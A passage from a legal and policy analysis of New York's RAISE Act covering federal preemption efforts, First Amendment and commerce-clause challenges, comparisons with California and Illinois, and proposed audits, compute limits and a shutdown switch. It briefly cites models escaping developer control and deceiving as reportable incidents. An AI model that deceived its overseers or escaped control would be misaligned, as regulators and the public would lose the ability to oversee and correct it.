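Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns tasks to several agencies.

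| Who | Task | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Set up on January 9, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11 | Not published by April 24 |
| Commerce Department | Limit some broadband funding for states on that list | Not issued by April 24 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | Proposed in July |
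| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard | Deadline runs from publication of Commerce's list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | Published on March 20 |

The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), in which the Attorney General created the task force, repeats the order's grounds for lawsuits: unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and any other illegality. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that Commerce and the FTC were more than a month past their deadlines.

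The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. The RAISE Act is an obvious candidate, and the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge it. Being listed would not suspend the act, but it could cost New York money, because the order also tells agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws while they receive the funds. New York could agree to stop enforcing the act even if no court had found it invalid, refuse the money, or challenge the condition.

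The FTC's proposal is a smaller threat. The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's AI law, which it said appeared to force companies to change their models' output for ideological reasons. It described such a law as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado's law, the RAISE Act differs because it does not dictate a model's answers. A developer might argue that a filter blocking questions about pathogens alters truthful output, but the developer chooses its own safeguards. The proposal is also for a policy statement, which explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind the states as a valid regulation could.

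Colorado's law is the only one the administration is known to have challenged in court. xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) could not confirm that the task force was responsible. On April 27, a magistrate judge temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. By July the law had changed so much that Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* called it repealed, while the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called it revised.

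The case shows that the administration will go to court before Commerce has finished its list. The Justice Department claimed that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups such as races and sexes. That argument would not help against New York, because the RAISE Act has no such requirement.

### Bills in Congress

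A federal statute would be a much surer way to displace the RAISE Act. Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the budget and defense bills in 2025 and failed both times, according to Roll Call (2026). The White House then asked Congress to turn its March framework into law by the end of 2026, Proskauer reported.

The most detailed attempt is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, it would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and leading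 labs would face audits twice a year. The draft is stricter than the RAISE Act on audits, which New York's final text does not require.

The draft's ban would probably cover most of the RAISE Act, since frameworks, thresholds and internal-use summaries all concern how companies develop models. New York could argue that a transparency report is about releasing a model rather than developing it. It would have a stronger argument that the ban doesn't cover its older consumer protection laws, because they don't target AI. ASSET could therefore probably still sue a developer that lied to business customers about its safety tests.

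Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A week later, the White House and members of Congress were discussing another trade, in which federal law would override some state AI laws in return for support on children's online safety. They had no agreement or bill text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted no significant AI legislation before the midterm elections.

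Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by January 3 dies, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Supporters of preemption could still try to attach it to a larger bill in December, but that approach has already failed twice.

The new Congress is unlikely to override state laws without replacing them. It may want strict federal rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a president who prefers light regulation could veto them. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the standoff will produce a modest compromise. A compromise is also the most likely threat to the RAISE Act, because Democrats might give up some state powers to get federal safety rules that Trump would sign. In October the top Democrat on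 the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The dispute over a patchwork of state laws

In the order, the White House argues that 50 sets of state rules are costly to follow, especially for start-ups, and that the United States needs a single light standard to win the AI race. The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the March framework that followed, while lawmakers in states with strong AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

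State attorneys general from both parties have opposed preemption. In November 2025, three dozen of them, including Letitia James, urged congressional leaders not to block state AI laws. They argued mainly that AI is already harming residents and that Congress has not provided a substitute, so removing state law would leave no oversight. They also already have investigators and subpoena powers. In June 2026, during federal negotiations, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI.

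The patchwork argument is sound in general, because a company with customers in every state can face dozens of definitions and deadlines. It is weaker against the RAISE Act, which largely matches California's law, covers few start-ups and lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reports. The White House's argument is stronger when applied to future laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states are increasingly regulating AI despite the order, and their laws may not stay this similar.

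The attorneys general argue persuasively that preemption could leave a gap, but their argument is weaker against a federal law with real enforcement. A national regulator could see every lab's incident reports and hire specialists that New York can't afford. If Congress created one, the main reason for state enforcement would be to have a second enforcer when the first is slow or unwilling to act.

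### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. An argument against the RAISE Act on this ground would have four premises:

1. A state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.
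2. Developers train one model for the whole country, so New York's rules effectively govern work done in California.
3. Complying with those rules is a heavy burden.
4. New Yorkers gain little, because one state's paperwork will not stop a global disaster.

The first premise comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. The decision is still the law, but challengers seldom win under it.

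The second premise is largely true, but the Supreme Court made it much less useful in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined breeding pigs. Almost all the pork sold there came from other states, and the producers argued that California was regulating their farms. All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere, but they divided over the *Pike* balancing test. Five voted to end the producers' case, some because they thought judges could not sensibly weigh farmers' costs against animal welfare, and others because they thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Six justices preserved the test, so a developer could still use it.

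A developer would struggle to establish the third premise. The companies most likely to qualify already write similar documents for California, and the added cost is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A challenger could point to the duty to report an incident in Ohio when the model involved also runs in New York, but New York has a reason to require that report, because a model that escapes its developer's control in Ohio may do the same in Buffalo.

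On the fourth premise, New York does not have to show that it can prevent a catastrophe alone. Earlier warning of an attack on its own hospitals is a local benefit, and judges are reluctant to decide for a legislature how much safety is worth. The argument is therefore weak overall, unless other states add conflicting duties and a court agrees to consider the combined burden.

A narrower challenge could do better, because courts are much stricter with laws that favor local interests over outsiders. The RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges in New York but not elsewhere, so a Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model could complain of unequal treatment. A commercial lab would have more trouble because it does not clearly compete with academic researchers. Even if a challenge succeeded, the court might only extend or remove the exemption.

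### The compelled speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says the result of a challenge depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
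| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |

The first two tests apply to commercial speech, such as advertising. A developer would want strict scrutiny, so it would first argue that a safety framework is not commercial speech. A framework offers nothing for sale, and part of it concerns models the company may never sell. New York could answer that customers use safety information to choose between models. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted similar reasoning in March 2026, when xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their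 training data (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). New York's argument is strong for a chatbot on the market but weak for the section of a framework that covers internal use.

The developer would next argue that the act demands opinions rather than facts. A release date is a fact, but whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a judgment on which experts disagree. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required at pregnancy centers opposed to abortion, because abortion was a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since blocked warnings about suspected carcinogens because scientists disagreed about the danger. It also blocked a law that made online services report on risks to children, reasoning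 that companies would have to give opinions about harmful content. That law is the most similar to the RAISE Act, and the ruling would be the developer's best precedent.

New York has a good reply for much of the act, because developers set their own thresholds and report their own test results without having to endorse the state's opinion. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. But the legislature chose the subject, "catastrophic risk," and defined it, so a company that thinks the idea is exaggerated must still discuss its models in those terms.

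Finally, the developer would argue that New York could protect the public while requiring companies to publish less, perhaps by collecting risk assessments privately. This argument matters under *Central Hudson* and even more under strict scrutiny. The state could reply that private filing would prevent customers and researchers from comparing a company's promises with its conduct, as The Midas Project did with OpenAI's documents. The duty to publish is also narrower because developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details.

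The AB 2013 case leaves open which test applies. Bernal refused to block the law, but he used *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other AI disclosure laws, even if the company loses.

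A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind courts in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit has read *Zauderer* more broadly, and in 2009 it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants must post calorie counts. A calorie count is much easier to verify than the chance of a catastrophe, so the state could not rely on that case to defend every disclosure requirement. It could probably still require the basic facts in transparency reports, and it would have a good chance of keeping the framework requirement. The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is the most vulnerable to challenge.

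The ban on false and misleading statements restricts speech instead of requiring it. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, but an executive's essay on the future of AI may not count as advertising. A court could therefore narrow the ban to statements made to sell or promote a product.

### Confidential filings

The speech argument is weaker against incident reports and internal-use summaries, because they are confidential and do not require the company to deliver a message to its customers. Governments also routinely require private reports of things like workplace injuries and suspicious bank transfers, and courts would hesitate to endanger all of those requirements.

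Confidentiality does not settle the constitutional question, though. The reports on risks to children in the Ninth Circuit case were also confidential, and California's Attorney General could see them only on request. The court objected to making companies form and record opinions about harmful content. Internal-use summaries also describe a company's judgment of risk. But New York's duty is narrower, since a company only has to summarize assessments it has already made, and those concern the behavior of its own software rather than other people's speech.

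The requirement to report incidents is even safer from a constitutional challenge, because most of an incident report is factual. A developer must use some judgment to explain why an event qualifies, especially when the event is a model's deception, but a factory also uses judgment when it reports that an injury was serious.

If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to make developers submit the same material to it privately. ASSET could then check the material if DIGIT shared it, but outside groups could not.

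### What a court order would do to ASSET's cases

A developer challenging the act would probably ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the lawsuit continues. The judge would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and how an order would affect the public.

The order might cover only part of the act. New York courts generally leave the rest of a statute in force if the legislature would have wanted it to stand alone.

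| Part suspended | Claims that would stop | Claims that could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Public summaries of risk assessments | Missing or incomplete summaries | Broken frameworks, false statements, unreported incidents |
| Publication of frameworks | Failure to publish | Failure to follow a framework, if the court leaves that duty in place |
| Ban on misleading statements | False-statement claims under the act | Deception claims under consumer law |
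| The whole act | Every claim under it | Deception claims under consumer law |

In the hypothetical case of the cancelled outside study, an order suspending the risk summaries would affect neither of ASSET's claims. If the order covered the ban on misleading statements instead, ASSET could continue with the claim about the broken framework and restate the other under section 349.

Federal judges usually stay out of a dispute once the state has started an enforcement case in its own courts, so a developer that ASSET had sued first would probably have to raise its constitutional objections as a defense there. The state judge could pause the case or decide the constitutional question. Federal judges have been less willing to stay out when the United States brings the challenge, so the Justice Department might still be able to contest the law in federal court.

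A court order won by one developer might not protect the others. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The case concerned a federal policy, but its reasoning seems to apply to state laws too. If xAI won an order for itself, ASSET could probably continue its cases against other labs until an appeals court ruled. A trade group's lawsuit could protect all its affected members.

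An injunction stops the state from enforcing a duty but does not repeal it. If New York won on appeal, ASSET could resume its paused cases and probably sue over violations from before the order. It is less certain that ASSET could also seek penalties for conduct during the suspension, because a company might fairly say that it had relied on a judge's order. In Colorado, the April order protected companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on the preliminary injunction. A developer in New York would want the same protection in writing. Without it, a cautious developer would keep preparing the documents and incident reports even while the state could not demand them.

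## How the duties compare with other states' laws, and proposals to extend them

From January 1, 2027, California, New York and Illinois will all have laws on frontier models in force. A developer that sells a model nationwide will have to comply with all three, and New York legislators already want to add to theirs.

### New York and California

The RAISE Act and California's SB 53 cover the same models and companies and require the same public documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' rules on frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Most of the differences concern how companies deal with the state.

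| | New York: RAISE Act | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
| Incident reports | To DIGIT within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Registration | Every two years, or sooner after material changes | None |
| Fee | A share of the state's oversight costs | None |
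| Rulemaking | General power for DIGIT | No comparable general power |
| Whistleblowers | No protection in the act, though the Labor Law covers many workers | Protection in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General, with DIGIT fining companies that fail to register | Attorney General |
| University research | Exempt at accredited New York institutions | No exemption |

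California's law has stronger whistleblower protections, but the RAISE Act is stricter on almost everything else. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act applies only to models with some connection to New York, and MultiState thinks this limit could help it survive a constitutional challenge.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is based heavily on New York's and California's laws and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce it, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Like California's law, it also protects employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

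The main addition is an annual independent audit, which no other state requires. Each large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied.

Illinois's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act, but large developers have until January 1, 2028 to meet its framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours, but accounts differ on when that duty begins. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa) gives 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the law starts in 2027 and the framework and audit duties follow later, so a cautious developer would be ready to report from January 2027.

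### What a company must do differently for New York

A large developer that already complies with SB 53 can probably use the same framework and transparency reports in New York. It also has to register, list its major owners, pay a fee and watch for new rules from DIGIT.

The company also needs a faster procedure for incidents. Suppose its engineers have good reason to believe at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027 that a critical safety incident has happened. New York's report is due at noon on Thursday, while California's is due on March 16 if the company discovered the incident that same Monday. The company could use the extra 12 days to write a better report for California, but officials in the two states may compare the reports. If the later report corrects the earlier one, the company would be wise to amend its New York filing the same day.

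From 2028, all three attorneys general could sue a developer for the same failure to follow its own framework, assuming Illinois penalizes that failure as the other two states do. The maximum penalties would total $3 million across the three states for a first violation in each, and $7 million for a later violation in each.

### Whether the strictest rule becomes the national one

Davis Wright Tremaine says the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard," and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws.

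Each description fits some of the duties. A company usually follows the strictest rule everywhere when keeping separate versions would cost more than it saves. This applies to a framework, because the company tests a model once for the whole country and anyone in Ohio can read what it publishes for New York. Confidential filings are different, because Ohio gets no incident reports under these laws. Its attorney general also can't sue under them.

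The Illinois auditor will examine practices that also protect people elsewhere, but the RAISE Act does not entitle New York to the findings. DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to make developers send it a copy.

### When the proposals could take effect

The New York proposals below are very unlikely to become law in time to bind developers on January 1, 2027. The bills are still in committee, and any that the legislature has not passed when its 2025–2026 session ends will lapse and need reintroducing. Two of them, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would take effect 30 days after enactment, so they would have to be enacted by December 2 to bind developers on January 1.

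### Outside audits and minimum standards

The RAISE Act makes a large developer describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check whether the developer kept its promises. The first May bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would require a yearly report from a "third party verifier" on four questions:

1. Did the developer comply with its framework?
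2. Where is the framework too unclear or thin to check?
3. Were the developer's redactions proper?
4. Do its statements about catastrophic risk, or about following its framework, conflict with what the verifier found?

The verifier would see everything the developer had sent DIGIT, the unredacted versions of its published documents, and any other material reasonably necessary for the job. It would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing. The full report would be exempt from public-records requests, but DIGIT and the Attorney General could inspect it on request.

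In the hypothetical case of the lab that cancelled an outside study, a verifier would probably have asked for the contract and found that the only completed study predated two months of extra training. ASSET could then have learned of the breach without an insider's tip, and perhaps without a dispute over a subpoena, but it might have had to wait a year because the audits are annual.

The developer would choose and pay its own auditor, which is an obvious weakness. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result and forbids either side from having a financial stake in the other. But a developer could still replace a tough auditor with a more lenient one the next year. DIGIT could make rules to protect auditors' independence, such as barring an auditor's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a period after they leave the auditor.

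Such an audit also can't fix a lenient framework, since a company that promises little will pass easily. Gounardes's other May bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), would address this by requiring DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk." That wording resembles the ban on unreasonably risky releases that the legislature dropped from the final RAISE Act, but the new standards would apply to a company's plan and not directly to its models. The bill has no penalty clause, but it may not need one because the Attorney General can already sue over a required document that is not "compliant."

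The two bills would require DIGIT to write the minimum standards and a system for accrediting auditors by July 2028, and to review both every year. The Attorney General would advise DIGIT on the minimum standards. From January 2029, developers could hire only accredited auditors. Failure to comply with the audit section would give ASSET a new ground for penalties.

The most practical objection is that there may be too few qualified auditors. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. New York's bill only partly addresses this. It delays accreditation until 2029 but would require audits as soon as it took effect, so firms that no state agency had vetted would conduct the first ones.

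California is trying to create a profession of AI auditors first. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a system for checking whether models comply with state law. Unlike Illinois, California does not appear to require every large developer to hire an auditor.

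Newsom also issued an order that month telling officials to speed up the system and explore further requirements for the most advanced developers, StateScoop reported. SB 53, like the RAISE Act, leaves companies largely to report on themselves, and the order addresses the same weakness as New York's audit bill. The order creates no duties in New York, but if the audit bill passed, DIGIT could save time by starting from California's list of auditors.

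Advocacy groups broadly support mandatory audits. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), organizations including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Congress to require independent audits while leaving states free to go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a federal audit bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source work. The concern about standards is reasonable, because an auditor can't usefully assess a promise to use "appropriate safeguards."

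### RAISE Act 2.0

In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a much more ambitious bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion developing their models over three years. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describes the penalties and the timing of risk assessments.

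| Weakness of the present act | What the bill would do | New work for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Rich start-ups with little revenue have only the lighter duties | Cover companies by what they spend | Checking development costs |
| Most incidents are reportable only after someone is hurt | Require notice within 72 hours of a significant increase in risk or in research automation | More reports for DIGIT to assess |
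| Companies judge their own safety | Require risk assessments every 90 days and evaluation by state-licensed examiners | Licensing and supervising examiners, presumably by DIGIT |
| The state can penalize a company but not stop it | Let DIGIT limit computing power and the Attorney General seek court orders | Technical judgments for DIGIT, urgent lawsuits for ASSET |
| Penalties are tiny for leading labs | Allow up to $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | Proving how long a violation lasted |

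The examiners would check more than the verifiers in the May bill, evaluating a company's safety practices and risk assessments as well as whether it had kept its promises. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws and supports the bill, told StateScoop that this was among its most important provisions. He pointed out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. Licensed examiners would have a legal right to records, which would make it harder for a company to delay or restrict their work.

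The bill also covers automated AI research, which the present act doesn't mention. This means using AI models to build better ones, for example by having them write training code and run experiments. The bill's supporters fear that this automation could make models more capable faster than people can make them safe. Companies would report every quarter how much of their research they had automated, which could be hard to measure consistently. If models write 90% of the code but people choose every experiment, one company might call its research mostly automated and another might not.

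The greatest change would be DIGIT's power to restrict the computing a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. DIGIT might have to decide within days whether a warning justified interrupting a training run that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it would have to rely on the company's own computing figures. Many of the machines would be in other states, and a developer could argue that New York has no authority to control a data center in Texas. That objection would be much stronger against a limit on computing than against a duty to file reports.

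A limit on one company could also let a less careful rival take the lead. The sponsors of the three state laws seem aware of this risk. In September, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, called on all frontier labs to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. It would avoid putting the first company to slow down at a disadvantage, but competitors would have to accept it. The RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York act without such an agreement, though only against companies within its jurisdiction.

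The most useful change for ASSET would be to restore its power to seek a court order halting a dangerous activity, including a model's deployment in New York, instead of seeking a penalty long after the release. ASSET would have to gather technical evidence quickly, which is harder than proving that a company missed a deadline.

Daily penalties would make long violations expensive but do less to deter short ones. A company that published its framework 100 days late could owe up to $100 million, even for a first violation. In the earlier example, a lab gained $6.3 million by skipping a week of testing. If the violation lasted seven days and the lab had an even chance of escaping a penalty, it would expect to pay at most $3.5 million. That expected penalty would keep growing if the violation continued until the lab completed the test.

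The groups that fought the first RAISE Act have more reason to oppose this one, because it could delay their members' products as well as add paperwork. Supporters can point to the incidents of 2026, which happened after the legislature settled for a transparency law.

### A shutdown requirement and the governor's plans

Governor Kathy Hochul has become more willing to regulate AI since she weakened the first bill. At a press conference in September, she raised the idea of an AI "kill switch" that either a company or the government could control. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called the announcement "a significant about-face" and said the idea followed California's lead.

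Hochul's proposal addresses a weakness in the present act, which requires a company to report an emergency but not to be able to end one. She had not published a bill by early December, so the main questions are open. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off the model's access to them, and a law could require it to practice doing so. But the company can't switch off copies that strangers have downloaded or stolen. If the government operated a shutdown switch, hospitals and utilities that rely on a model could lose it without warning, and hackers would have a reason to attack the switch.

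Requiring companies to build and test their own switches would therefore be easier to defend than having the state operate one. DIGIT would have to set the standard and perhaps watch the tests, and ASSET could sue companies that failed to comply. Developers could reasonably ask who would decide that an emergency had begun.

Hochul's next opportunity to propose legislation is her State of the State address in January 2027. When she signed a five-year moratorium on selling toys with AI chatbots, she promised to make AI regulation a major theme of the address, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, November 24, 2026). That promise does not commit her to the RAISE Act 2.0 or to any particular shutdown rule. Her position matters because the sponsors need her signature again.
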